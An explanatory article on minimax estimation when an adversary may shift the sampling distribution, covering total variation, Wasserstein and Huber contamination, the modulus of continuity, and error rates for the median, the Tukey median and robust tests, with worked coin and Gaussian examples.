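# Minimax Estimation When an Adversary Shifts the Sampling Distribution

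## What does it mean to estimate when an adversary chooses the sampling distribution?

Statistical estimation means inferring a property of a probability distribution, such as its mean, from a limited number of samples. Textbook theory assumes that the samples come from the distribution of interest, but robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, does not. The analyst wants to estimate a property of one distribution, the *clean distribution*, but receives samples from another, the *sampling distribution*, which may differ from the clean one by up to a stated amount, the *budget*. The central question is how small an error the analyst can guarantee, which depends on the budget, the number of samples, the number of dimensions and the property itself.

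Gaps between the two distributions arise in many ways. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) mentions natural outliers in biological data and deliberate poisoning, where someone plants fake examples in the data used to train a machine-learning model. The theory models all such cases as the work of an adversary who picks the sampling distribution that does the most harm within the budget. This pessimism is useful because a guarantee that holds against the worst choice also holds against any accidental shift of the same size, so the analyst doesn't need to know how the corruption came about.

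### A coin with a shifted bias

An analyst wants to know the probability p that a coin lands heads. Before the tosses, an adversary may bend the coin so that it lands heads with probability q instead, where q lies within ε of p. The analyst knows ε, sees n tosses of the bent coin and never sees the original. The obvious estimate is the fraction of heads, and its average squared error splits into two parts:

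average of (fraction − p)² = q(1 − q)/n + (q − p)²

The term q(1 − q)/n comes from the randomness of the tosses and shrinks as n grows, while (q − p)² comes from the adversary and does not depend on n. The example below uses p = 0.50, ε = 0.05 and a coin bent as far as the budget allows, to q = 0.55.

| Tosses | Random error (standard deviation) | Shift | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
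| 100 | 0.0497 | 0.05 | 0.0705 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.05 | 0.0502 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0500 |

Going from ten thousand tosses to a million improves the estimate by about 0.0002. Nearly all of what remains is the shift.

No formula for estimating p can guarantee an expected squared error below ε², however many times the coin is tossed. Suppose that ε = 0.05 and the bent coin lands heads 55% of the time. The original may have had p = 0.50, in which case the adversary raised it, or p = 0.60, in which case the adversary lowered it. The tosses follow the same distribution either way, so no formula can tell the two cases apart. Whatever number a the analyst reports, the average of (a − 0.50)² and (a − 0.60)² is (a − 0.55)² + 0.0025, which is at least 0.0025. The expected squared error is therefore at least 0.0025, or ε², in at least one of the two cases.

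For the upper bound, q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, so the fraction of heads has an expected squared error of at most ε² + 1/(4n). The best possible guarantee therefore lies between ε² and ε² + 1/(4n). As n grows, both bounds approach ε². Taking the square root gives the coin's *limiting error*, the error that remains with unlimited samples, which is ε. At ε = 1/2 the tosses no longer help, because a coin that now lands heads half the time could have started with any p. Always answering 0.5 then gives as good a guarantee as any other method.

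### Risk and the best worst case

Three terms let us generalize the coin argument. An *estimator* is a rule that turns samples into a guess. A *loss* measures how wrong a guess is, for instance by the squared difference between the guess and the truth. The *risk* of an estimator is its expected loss, the average over all possible samples.

Risk depends on the truth, which the analyst does not know. For 100 tosses of an honest coin, the fraction of heads has risk 0.0025 if p = 0.5 and 0.0009 if p = 0.9. This makes "the best estimator" an awkward phrase. A rule that answers 0.5 whatever happens has zero risk on a fair coin, so nothing beats it there, and it is hopeless on a coin that always lands heads. The usual way out is to judge every estimator at the truth that suits it least. The *minimax risk*, an idea for which Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics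 with AI Assistance*, credits a 1949 paper by Wald, is the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can achieve:

minimax risk = min over estimators of (max over clean distributions of the risk)

In the coin example, the fraction of heads in 100 uncorrupted tosses has a worst-case risk of 0.0025. If an analyst adds five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails before taking the fraction, the risk is 1/484, about 0.0021, for every value of p. No rule has a lower worst-case risk. This rule has the lowest possible average risk when the values of p are weighted by a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 5. Because its risk is the same for every p, any rule with a lower worst-case risk would also have a lower average risk, which is impossible.

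An adversary brings in a second unknown. Write P for the clean distribution, Q for the sampling distribution, θ(P) for the property that the analyst wants and D for whatever distance the budget limits. Then

minimax risk under shift = min over estimators of (max over pairs P, Q with D(P, Q) within the budget of the expected loss between the estimate, computed from n samples of Q, and θ(P))

The samples come from Q, but the loss compares the estimate with a property of P. This is the only difference from the textbook definition of minimax risk, and it disappears when the budget is zero, because Q must then equal P. The maximum is over pairs (P, Q) because the analyst knows neither distribution and must use one estimator for every pair. The maximum comes after the analyst chooses the estimator, so the adversary in effect knows the estimator and picks the pair that gives it the highest risk.

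P belongs to a class that the analyst chooses beforehand, such as all Gaussians with variance one, but Q may fall outside it. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) uses this setup. Its basic adversary is *oblivious*, meaning that it fixes Q before the analyst draws any sample. An *adaptive* adversary sees the clean sample and then alters it.

### Two ways to measure a shift

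The definition leaves D open, and the choice matters a great deal. The two most common distances in the literature are both based on couplings. A coupling of P and Q is a procedure that produces pairs of points, one clean and one corrupted, so that the clean points alone follow P and the corrupted points alone follow Q. Many couplings usually exist for the same P and Q.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the smallest probability, over all ways of pairing their samples, that the paired samples differ. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, likewise describe two distributions as ε-close if some pairing makes the samples agree with probability 1 − ε. For the coin, we can build such a pairing from one random number between 0 and 1. The clean toss is heads if the number is below 0.50,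 and the corrupted toss is heads if it is below 0.55. The two tosses differ only when the number falls between 0.50 and 0.55, which happens 5% of the time. No pairing can make them differ less often, because the two coins' rates of heads differ by 5 percentage points.

*Wasserstein distance* also uses pairings, but it measures the average distance between partners under the pairing that makes this average smallest. People often picture it as moving earth from where P puts its mass to where Q puts its mass.

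Suppose the data are 100 readings, the whole numbers from 1 to 100. If the adversary changes one reading by a million, the total variation distance is 0.01 because the other 99 readings are unchanged, but the Wasserstein distance is 10,000, the average change per reading (1,000,000/100). If the adversary instead adds 0.01 to every reading, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because no new reading equals an old one. An adversary with a small budget in one distance can therefore make changes that would need a much larger budget in the other.

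The word "smallest" matters in both definitions. Suppose the readings come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the adversary shifts the whole curve by 0.01. If we pair each point with its own shifted copy, every pair differs. But the two curves overlap almost completely, and a better pairing gives most points an identical partner, so the total variation distance is only about 0.004. A slight shift of a smooth curve is therefore a small change under both distances, while a slight shift of a finite list of distinct readings is small only under Wasserstein distance.

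The two budgets also have different units. A total variation budget ε is a share of the probability and has no unit. A Wasserstein budget ρ is a length in the units of the data, so ρ = 0.01 for readings in metres is the same budget as ρ = 1 for readings in centimetres. For the coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the two distances are equal because every changed toss moves exactly one unit. Wasserstein distance also has several orders. Order 1 is the plain average above, and order 2 is the root mean square of the moves, which gives concentrated attacks more weight. For example, moving one point in a hundred by one unit gives a distance of 0.01 at order 1 and 0.1 at order 2.

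A Wasserstein adversary of order 1 can shift the mean by at most ρ, as Zhu and colleagues observe, so estimating a mean against that adversary is easy. Under total variation, the analyst must restrict the clean distribution to some class for the problem to be worth solving, because two distributions can be very close and still have means arbitrarily far apart if one puts a small probability on distant values. Diakonikolas and Kane give an extreme example, a family in which each distribution puts probability ε on its own mean and no other value has positive probability. With clean data, the analyst can wait until some value appears twice and report it with no error. An adversary who may replace an ε fraction of the samples can remove every copy of that value, and with it all information about the mean.

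### Huber contamination

Much of the classical literature works with a more limited adversary. In *Huber contamination*, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the sampling distribution is a mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εN

where N is any distribution the adversary likes. Each sample is a clean draw with probability 1 − ε and comes from N otherwise. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, pose their estimation problem in just this way.

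A Huber adversary can only add outliers, so every event keeps at least a 1 − ε fraction of its clean probability. If ε = 0.01, a value with clean probability 0.01 still appears with probability at least 0.0099, whereas a total variation shift of the same size can remove it completely. For a fair coin with ε = 0.05, the Huber mixture gives heads with probability q equal to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 plus anything from 0 to 0.05, so q stays between 0.475 and 0.525. A total variation adversary can move q anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. Every Huber contamination is a total variation shift of at most ε, but not every such shift is a Huber contamination, which is why Diakonikolas and Kane call the total variation adversary strictly stronger.

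How much the extra power helps the adversary depends on the clean distribution. Zhu and colleagues break any total variation shift into a deletion followed by an addition, and they consider deletion less harmful because added mass can be placed arbitrarily far away. Deleting the top 1% of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lowers the mean by about 0.027, whereas placing 1% of the mass at a million raises it to 10,000. Deletion becomes dangerous when rare values contribute much of the quantity the analyst wants to estimate, as in the vanishing-mean example.

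### Attacks after training, and distributionally robust optimisation

In all of these settings, the adversary corrupts the data before the analyst sees them, and the analyst wants to estimate a property of the clean distribution. Other adversaries act after the analyst has learned from clean data. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, study an adversary who perturbs the inputs on which the finished model has to predict. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, study one who shifts the entire test distribution within a Wasserstein budget. Distributionally robust optimisation seeks a decision that performs well over a set of distributions around the observed data. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe it as a hedge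 against a shift that follows the decision, whereas robust statistics tries to correct contamination that came before it.

### From Huber to high dimensions

The field began with a 1964 paper by Huber. He considered repeated measurements of a single quantity, normal except for a fraction ε of gross errors, and looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance in large samples. That estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. It penalises small deviations by their square, as the mean does, and large ones only in proportion to their size. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to hold approximately. Huber also noticed the ambiguity of the bent coin, that several true values can fit the same contaminated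 distribution. He thought it negligible in practice and a nuisance for the theory, and avoided it with conventions such as assuming symmetric errors. In the minimax theory of shifts, though, this ambiguity determines the limiting error.

Donoho and Liu (1988), in *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals*, analysed a more general rule that applies to almost any problem. It finds the distribution in the clean class nearest to the sampling distribution Q and reports that distribution's property. The true P is within the budget of Q, so the nearest clean distribution is too, and by the triangle inequality it is within twice the budget of P. The error is therefore at most the *modulus of continuity* at twice the budget, which is the largest difference in the property between two clean distributions that far apart. Donoho and Liu showed that the rule is never more than twice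 as sensitive to contamination as the best rule that gives the right answer on clean distributions. They also cautioned that a neighbourhood defined by a convenient distance may be too small to contain the departures that occur in practice, which is still a concern.

Neither advance gave analysts an estimator they could compute in hundreds of dimensions. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the classical work had settled the minimax risk for several basic problems, but estimators such as the Tukey median, which attains it for a Gaussian mean, are NP-hard to compute in general. Simple substitutes, such as the median of each coordinate, can have an error of order ε√d in d dimensions, which at d = 10,000 is a hundred times the best possible order, ε. In 2016 two teams independently published polynomial-time algorithms that avoid the √d factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues obtained errors that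 do not depend on the dimension, and Lai and colleagues obtained errors that grow only with √(log d).

Work on robust estimation under Wasserstein budgets began later still, and Dobriban credits Zhu and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Liu and Loh with starting it. In December 2025 he reported the optimal error rate for estimating a density at a point under Wasserstein shifts. His earlier upper and lower bounds for this problem had not matched, and GPT-5 Pro suggested some of the key steps in the solution.

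## How much error remains when data are unlimited?

With unlimited samples, the analyst can work out the sampling distribution Q exactly, so chance plays no further part. Some error remains because several clean distributions may lie within the budget of the same Q. The limiting error therefore solves a problem with no samples in it. The analyst picks a rule a(Q) that turns a whole distribution into an answer, and

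limiting error = min over rules of (max over pairs P, Q with D(P, Q) ≤ ε of the loss between a(Q) and θ(P))

where P must belong to the clean class. The formulas in this section use ε for the budget, and the Wasserstein budget ρ takes its place where D is a Wasserstein distance. Zhu and colleagues call this quantity the population limit and trace it to Donoho and Liu's 1988 work. They note that the oblivious and the adaptive adversary become identical here, since an unlimited clean sample tells the adversary nothing that P did not already tell it.

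### Two clean distributions behind the same data

Suppose that an adversary may contribute 5% of the readings, as in Huber contamination, and the analyst finds that 95% of the readings equal 1 and 5% equal 20. The clean reading may always be 1, in which case the adversary added all the 20s. Or the clean distribution may produce a 20 with probability 1/19, in which case the adversary added only 1s. The clean mean is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Both cases produce the same distribution Q, so more readings cannot distinguish them. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 1.5, which is off by 0.5 in both cases. *Robust dimension-free estimation of simple random tensors* (2026) derives a lower bound from a similar pair of distributions.

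The argument works for any two clean distributions P₁ and P₂ that lie within the budget of a common Q. The analyst sees only Q, so the answer a is the same whichever of the two is true. The triangle inequality gives

|θ(P₁) − θ(P₂)| ≤ |a − θ(P₁)| + |a − θ(P₂)|

so at least one of the errors on the right is at least half the difference on the left. Guessing at random doesn't help. For any randomised rule, as Zhu and colleagues show, the probability of an error at least that large under P₁ and the same probability under P₂ add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least one half. The bound also holds at every finite sample size, because n draws from Q have the same distribution in both cases.

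If the outlying value in the example is 1,901 instead of 20, the two candidate means become 1 and 101, and no rule can guarantee an error below 50. The analyst therefore has to restrict the clean class.

### The modulus of continuity

To find the limiting error this way, one would have to search for the worst P₁, P₂ and Q together, and Q can be almost anything. The modulus of continuity removes Q from the search. In symbols, for a numerical property θ,

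m(t) = the largest |θ(P₁) − θ(P₂)| over clean distributions P₁ and P₂ with D(P₁, P₂) ≤ t

or the least upper bound if no largest difference exists. For other losses, Zhu and colleagues replace |θ(P₁) − θ(P₂)| by the loss that an analyst suffers under P₁ after reporting the best answer for P₂.

Two distributions within ε of the same Q are at most 2ε apart, by the triangle inequality. The lower bound needs the converse, that any two clean distributions at most 2ε apart have some Q within ε of both. For total variation, a half-and-half mixture of P₁ and P₂ is such a Q. Mixing scales total variation distance in proportion, a fact that *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses to build distributions at intermediate levels of contamination, so the mixture lies exactly half as far from each distribution as they lie from each other. For Wasserstein distance, one can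 pair the points of P₁ and P₂ in the cheapest way and move each halfway towards its partner. Under both distances, then,

limiting error ≥ m(2ε)/2

For the bent coin, the property is the probability of heads, so m(t) = t and the bound is ε. This agrees with the direct calculation in the previous section.

Huber contamination needs its own calculation because it is not a distance. An adversary can turn a clean bell curve into one with outliers by adding mass, but cannot turn the result back. Let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of P₁ and P₂. A Q that could have come from either must be at least (1 − ε)p₁ and at least (1 − ε)p₂ everywhere, hence at least (1 − ε) times the larger of the two. The larger of two densities has total mass 1 + TV, where TV is the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂. A common Q therefore exists exactly when (1 − ε)(1 + TV) ≤ 1, which rearranges to

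TV ≤ ε/(1 − ε)

*Junction Geometry Survives an Unidentifiable Blur* (2026) uses this construction to show that two parameter values can be indistinguishable at every sample size. In Huber's model, the adversary can make two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.0526 at ε = 0.05. A total variation adversary can do so up to a distance of 0.10. Huber's model therefore has a lower bound of m(ε/(1 − ε))/2, where m is the modulus measured in total variation. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) shows that, for several kinds of covariance matrix, the finite-sample minimax risk has the order of the uncontaminated risk or the modulus, whichever is larger.

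### Projecting onto the clean class

The minimum distance estimator of Donoho and Liu nearly achieves the lower bound. It returns θ(R), where R is the clean distribution nearest to Q. R and the true P both lie within ε of Q, so they are within 2ε of each other, and the error |θ(P) − θ(R)| is at most m(2ε).

The bound involves only pairs of distributions inside the class, even when the adversary chooses a Q that looks nothing like a clean distribution. Suppose the clean class contains the normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the true mean is 0 and the adversary places 5% of the mass at a million. The normal curve centred at 0 overlaps with this Q more than any other in the class, so the projection in total variation recovers the mean exactly.

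The recipe uses neither ε nor the loss, which Zhu and colleagues count as practical advantages. An analyst who knows ε can choose any clean R within ε of Q, even if it is not the nearest, and the proof still works. According to Donoho and Liu, the minimum distance estimator also tolerates at least half as much contamination as the best possible rule before its error becomes unlimited. For the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities, they also proved that the estimator has the smallest sensitivity to contamination of any rule that gives the right answer on clean distributions.

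### When the two bounds agree

Together the two arguments give

m(2ε)/2 ≤ limiting error ≤ m(2ε)

Zhu and colleagues give the conditions for this result in their Appendix D. The distance D and the loss must be pseudometrics, which means they are symmetric, satisfy the triangle inequality and are zero between any point and itself. The distributions must also form a complete convex space under D, which guarantees that any two of them have a midpoint. Total variation and Wasserstein distance of order 1 both meet these conditions. If midpoints are missing but the other conditions hold, the minimum distance estimator is still within a factor of two of the best rule. Squared error violates the triangle inequality, but the analyst can apply the result to the unsquared error and square both bounds.

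A classification example from Zhu and colleagues shows that the condition on the loss matters. An analyst chooses a threshold and labels points above it "yes" and points below it "no". The loss is the share of points with the wrong label. Let ε = 0.05, and let the clean class contain only the two distributions in this table.

| Point | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | probability 0.90, label "no" | probability 0.90, label "no" |
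| 1.5 | probability 0.01, label "yes" | probability 0.09, label "no" |
| 2.5 | probability 0.09, label "yes" | probability 0.01, label "no" |

The distributions are 0.10 apart in total variation, so the same Q can come from either. The best rule for the second distribution always answers "no" and mislabels 10% of the first, so the modulus is at least 0.10. But a threshold at 2 mislabels only 1% of either distribution, so the limiting error is at most 0.01. Other choices of the probabilities make the gap arbitrarily large. The lower bound fails because this loss has no triangle inequality, so one rule can do well on both distributions even though the best rule for one does badly on the other.

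For a single numerical property with absolute error, under a distance that has midpoints, the limiting error is exactly m(2ε)/2. An analyst who knows ε can compute θ(P) for every clean P within ε of Q. Any two of these values differ by at most m(2ε), so the middle of their range is within m(2ε)/2 of the true value.

In several dimensions, there may be no point within half the diameter of every candidate mean. If three candidates are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the centre is about 0.58 from each. In any number of dimensions, a ball of radius L/√2 can cover a convex body of diameter L. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to estimate a Gaussian mean in the presence of added outliers. For each direction, the method finds a slab that must contain the true mean, and its estimate is the centre of a ball that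 covers the intersection of all the slabs. To leading order in ε, the total variation distance between the estimated and the true Gaussian is at most ε/√2. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee less than ε/2, which leaves a gap of a factor of √2.

The modulus describes the error that remains with unlimited data, and its usefulness with finite samples varies by problem. *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) gives estimating the location of a uniform distribution as an example where the modulus does not lead to the optimal result.

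### The mean of a Gaussian

Let the clean distribution be normal with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1. Two such curves with means δ apart cross halfway between them, and the total variation distance between them is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Setting this equal to 2ε gives the largest gap that the adversary can hide,

δ = 2Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε)

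where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal quantile. Half of this gap is the lower bound. At ε = 0.05 it is Φ⁻¹(0.55), about 0.126. The adversary can present a half-and-half mixture of two normal curves with means 0 and 0.251, and the analyst cannot know which of them is the clean one.

The median attains this bound. A total variation shift of ε changes the probability of any event by at most ε. At least half of Q lies at or above its median, so at least 1/2 − ε of the clean distribution lies there. The median of Q is therefore no higher than the clean quantile at 1/2 + ε, which is μ + Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε). By symmetry, it is no lower than μ − Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε). The median's worst error therefore equals the limiting error, which is half the error bound that the general proof gives for the minimum distance estimator.

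Under Huber contamination, the median moves furthest when the adversary puts all the outliers on one side. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, sets (1 − ε)Φ(b) equal to 1/2 and obtains the worst error

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

which is about 0.066 at ε = 0.05. Loh proves that no translation-invariant estimator does better. These are the estimators whose answer rises by c when every reading rises by c. Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, credit the theorem to Huber's 1964 paper. The indistinguishability argument gives the same bound without the restriction. Two normal curves with means 2b apart have a total variation distance of exactly ε/(1 − ε), so they can share a Q, and every rule errs by at least b on one of them.

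The total variation adversary does about twice as much damage because it can delete clean readings as well as add bad ones. Suppose there are 1,000 readings and ε = 0.05. A Huber adversary supplies 50 very large readings and leaves 950 clean ones. The median is then about the 500th smallest clean reading, which is the clean quantile at 0.526. A total variation adversary replaces the 50 lowest of 1,000 clean readings with 50 very large ones. The median is then about the 550th smallest of the original 1,000, which is the clean quantile at 0.55. Deleting the 50 low readings accounts for roughly half of the shift from 0.5 to 0.55.

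The factor of two holds only for small budgets, as the following values of the median's worst error show.

| Budget ε | Total variation | Huber contamination | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 1.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.066 | 1.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.253 | 0.140 | 1.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.524 | 0.319 | 1.65 |
| 0.40 | 1.282 | 0.967 | 1.32 |
| 0.49 | 2.326 | 2.062 | 1.13 |

For a clean distribution with standard deviation σ, every error in the table is multiplied by σ.

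The sample mean can have arbitrarily large error under either budget. With unlimited data it equals the mean of Q. If a Huber adversary places a fraction ε of the mass at a point M, the mean moves by ε(M − μ), which grows without limit as M does. A total variation adversary can do the same. In a finite sample, a single corrupted reading can move the sample mean arbitrarily far, as *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out. The assumption that the clean distribution is normal keeps the modulus finite, but the sample mean does not use it.

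At ε = 1/2 no estimator works, not even the median, because the condition for confusing two distributions becomes TV ≤ 1 under both models, and every pair satisfies it. The error rises slowly as ε approaches 1/2. Peng and Neykov (2026) proved in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* that the squared error due to contamination is of order σ²ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)) for every ε below 1/2. The result holds in any dimension and against an adversary who sees the sample first. Even if the adversary controls 49.99% of the probability, the median of a one-dimensional Gaussian is off by at most 3.7 standard deviations.

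The median's tolerance of corruption does not carry over fully to higher dimensions. The usual generalisation, the Tukey median, is the deepest point of a distribution, where the depth of a point is the smallest probability on one side of any plane through it. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) shows that a total variation budget of 1/4 can make its error unlimited for symmetric distributions in three or more dimensions. The paper's example puts probability 1/4 on each corner of a flat square. The adversary lifts one corner far above the others, which turns the square into a tetrahedron. Every point inside the tetrahedron has depth 1/4, so the Tukey median may be arbitrarily far from the square's centre. For the same class of distributions, a minimum distance estimator that compares distributions only by their probabilities on either side of a plane withstands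 any budget below 1/2, and no translation-equivariant method can do better.

In one dimension, the corresponding distance compares the probabilities below each threshold and is called Kolmogorov distance. It equals total variation for two normal curves with the same variance, so the modulus for the Gaussian mean does not change. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) applies a minimum distance estimator of this kind to the mean of a Gaussian when some observations are missing. But Donoho and Liu (1988), in *Pathologies of some Minimum Distance Estimators*, warned that estimates based on Kolmogorov or total variation distance can have very large variances at distributions arbitrarily close to the normal model, and may not even converge. This is consistent with the upper bound, which limits the estimate's distance from the truth but allows it to keep moving within that range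 as data accumulate.

The median is also less efficient than the sample mean on clean data. Martin and Zamar give its efficiency at the Gaussian as 2/π, so it needs about 57% more readings to reach the same variance. With unlimited data this disadvantage disappears.

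## How do sampling error and corruption combine in a finite sample?

With finite data, an estimate is subject to both sampling error and corruption. Under Huber contamination with ε below 1/5, the median of a one-dimensional Gaussian sample has squared error of order σ²(1/n + ε²), and *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) notes that this is the best possible order. Two quantities have the same *order* when their ratio stays between two positive constants that do not depend on n, d or ε. A sum of two positive terms has the same order as the larger term, because it is at least that term and at most twice it. The median's squared error is therefore also of order σ² max(1/n, ε²).

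### The larger of two terms

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, looked for a general rule of this kind. Half of it is a lower bound from their covariance paper. For squared error, it amounts to

minimax risk ≥ max(clean risk, m(ε/(1 − ε))²/4)

where the clean risk is the minimax risk without corruption and m is the modulus of continuity in total variation. For small budgets, ε/(1 − ε) is close to ε, so the second term is in effect the squared modulus at ε.

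The proof combines two options that the adversary always has. The adversary can set the contaminating distribution N equal to P, so that Q = P and the analyst faces the clean problem, or it can present a Q that fits two clean distributions equally well, as in the previous section. An estimator's worst case is at least as bad as either option.

This lower bound holds for any clean class if the loss between θ₁ and θ₂ is always at most a constant times the sum of their losses against any third value. Squared error satisfies this loose form of the triangle inequality with the constant 2.

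### Choosing between candidates with robust tests

The upper bound is harder to prove because a single estimator has to do well against both options. Chen and colleagues build such an estimator from tests between pairs of candidates.

Let P₀ and P₁ be two clean distributions, and let A be the set of readings that are more likely under P₀ than under P₁. The *Scheffé test* picks the distribution whose probability for A is closer to the fraction of the sample that falls in A. For two normal curves with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 1, A contains every reading below 0.5, and its probability is 0.691 under the first curve and 0.309 under the second. Suppose that the true mean is 0 and the adversary changes 5% of 10,000 readings to one million each. The fraction in A falls to about 0.657, and the test still picks the right curve. The classical likelihood ratio test compares the sample mean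 with 0.5, so it would pick the wrong curve after even one such change, which raises the mean by about 100.

The two candidates' probabilities for A differ by exactly their total variation distance, TV. The test can therefore go wrong only if the fraction in A strays from its clean probability by at least TV/2. The adversary can supply at most ε of that, so chance must supply the rest. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a fraction is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives

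probability of a wrong choice ≤ 2 exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2)

whenever TV is greater than 2ε. For the two normal curves with ε = 0.05, the bound is about 0.04 with 100 readings and 0.0007 with 200. Nothing in the argument requires the adversary to be of Huber's kind, so the bound also holds for any total variation shift of at most ε.

Of the earlier robust tests, Huber's has the smallest possible error. It clips each reading's likelihood ratio so that no single reading can dominate, but its clipping points depend on ε. Tests by Le Cam and Birgé tolerate small shifts in Hellinger distance, but a Huber contamination of size ε can be as far as √(2ε) from the clean distribution in that distance. Their tests therefore lead to a squared error of order ε instead of ε². At ε = 0.01, the difference is a factor of 100.

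To turn tests into an estimator, the analyst draws up a list of M candidates such that every clean distribution is within δ of one of them in total variation. The estimator runs the test on every pair and reports the candidate that loses least often. With fewer than M² pairs, the chance that some important test goes wrong is at most about M² times the chance for one test, and a sample whose size is proportional to log M is enough to offset this. A longer list contains a candidate closer to the truth but requires more tests. With the best compromise, the squared total variation error is of order

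max( min over δ of [log M(δ)/n + δ²], ε² )

Under mild conditions, the first term is the clean risk, by an earlier result of Yang and Barron. The second is the squared modulus, because the loss is itself total variation distance. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree.

The upper bound requires two conditions that the lower bound doesn't. A finite list must exist for every δ, which rules out a Gaussian mean that could lie anywhere in space. The loss must also be within constant factors of total variation distance. Linear regression with Gaussian predictors and noise qualifies if the coefficients are bounded, because the total variation distance between two such models is within constant factors of the prediction error. If at most s of the d coefficients are nonzero, Chen and colleagues obtain a squared prediction error of order σ² max(s log(ed/s)/n, ε²), even when the adversary corrupts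 the predictors as well as the responses. For some other losses, a separate inequality can extend the result. *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) does this for Gaussian mixtures with Hellinger distance as the loss.

### The mean of a Gaussian in d dimensions

Let the clean distribution be normal in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and an unknown mean, and let the loss be the squared length of the error. Without corruption, the sample mean has risk d/n, because each coordinate contributes 1/n. The corruption term does not grow with d. Two of these distributions differ only along the line that joins their means, so their total variation distance is the same as in one dimension, and the modulus is of order ε. Chen and colleagues proved in the covariance paper that the minimax risk is of order

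max(d/n, ε²)

and that the Tukey median attains it. They assume that ε is below 1/5, but add that the proof works for any ε safely below 1/3. The table gives the larger term for d = 100.

| Samples n | d/n | ε = 0.01 (ε² = 0.0001) | ε = 0.05 (ε² = 0.0025) | ε = 0.2 (ε² = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

With d = 100 and 10,000 samples, corrupting 1% or even 5% of the samples doesn't change the error's order of magnitude, because the sampling error is already larger than the error from corruption. Corruption becomes the larger source of error when ε exceeds √(d/n), which is 0.1 here, or 1,000 bad samples. With a million samples, the threshold falls to 0.01. The tolerable number of bad samples, √(nd), rises to 10,000, but it grows more slowly than n.

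More data helps little once n passes d/ε², where the two terms are equal. That threshold is a million samples for ε = 0.01, 40,000 for ε = 0.05 and 2,500 for ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.2, increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million gains almost nothing.

The table's entries are accurate only up to constant factors. At ε = 0.05 with a million samples, the entry is 0.0025, but under Huber contamination no estimator can guarantee a risk below 0.0044, the square of the limiting error of 0.066 from the previous section.

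Some estimators tolerate more corruption than others before their error rate worsens. The coordinatewise median has a worst-case squared error of order d max(1/n, ε²), so it keeps the clean rate only up to about √n bad samples. With 10,000 samples, that is about 100 bad ones, while the Tukey median tolerates about 1,000.

Knowing more about the mean also lowers the threshold. Peng and Neykov show that if at most s coordinates of the mean are nonzero, the sampling term falls from d/n to s log(ed/s)/n, as long as ε is not close to 1/2. The corruption term stays the same, because the adversary only needs to shift the mean along one of the coordinates that may be nonzero. With s = 5, d = 100 and n = 10,000, the sampling term drops from 0.01 to 0.002 and the threshold drops from ε = 0.1 to about 0.045, so the 5% corruption that was harmless in the table now matters.

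The number of bad samples in Huber's model is random, but *Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes* (2025) uses a fixed number. This difference does not change the rate for estimating a Gaussian mean, because the bad fraction varies around ε with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is at most the order of the sampling term.

### A density at one point

Corruption does far more damage when the analyst wants the height of a density at a single point, for example the density of incomes at exactly the poverty line. Liu and Gao (2018), in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, assume that the clean density has smoothness β. Roughly speaking, β = 1 means that the slope is bounded and β = 2 that the curvature is. Under Huber contamination, the minimax squared error is of order

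max( n^(−2β/(2β+1)), ε^(2β/(β+1)) )

The first term is the classical rate for clean data. For β = 2 and n = 100,000, it equals 0.0001. For the same β, the corruption term is ε^(4/3), which reaches 0.0001 at ε = 0.001, so corruption starts to matter when one reading in a thousand is bad.

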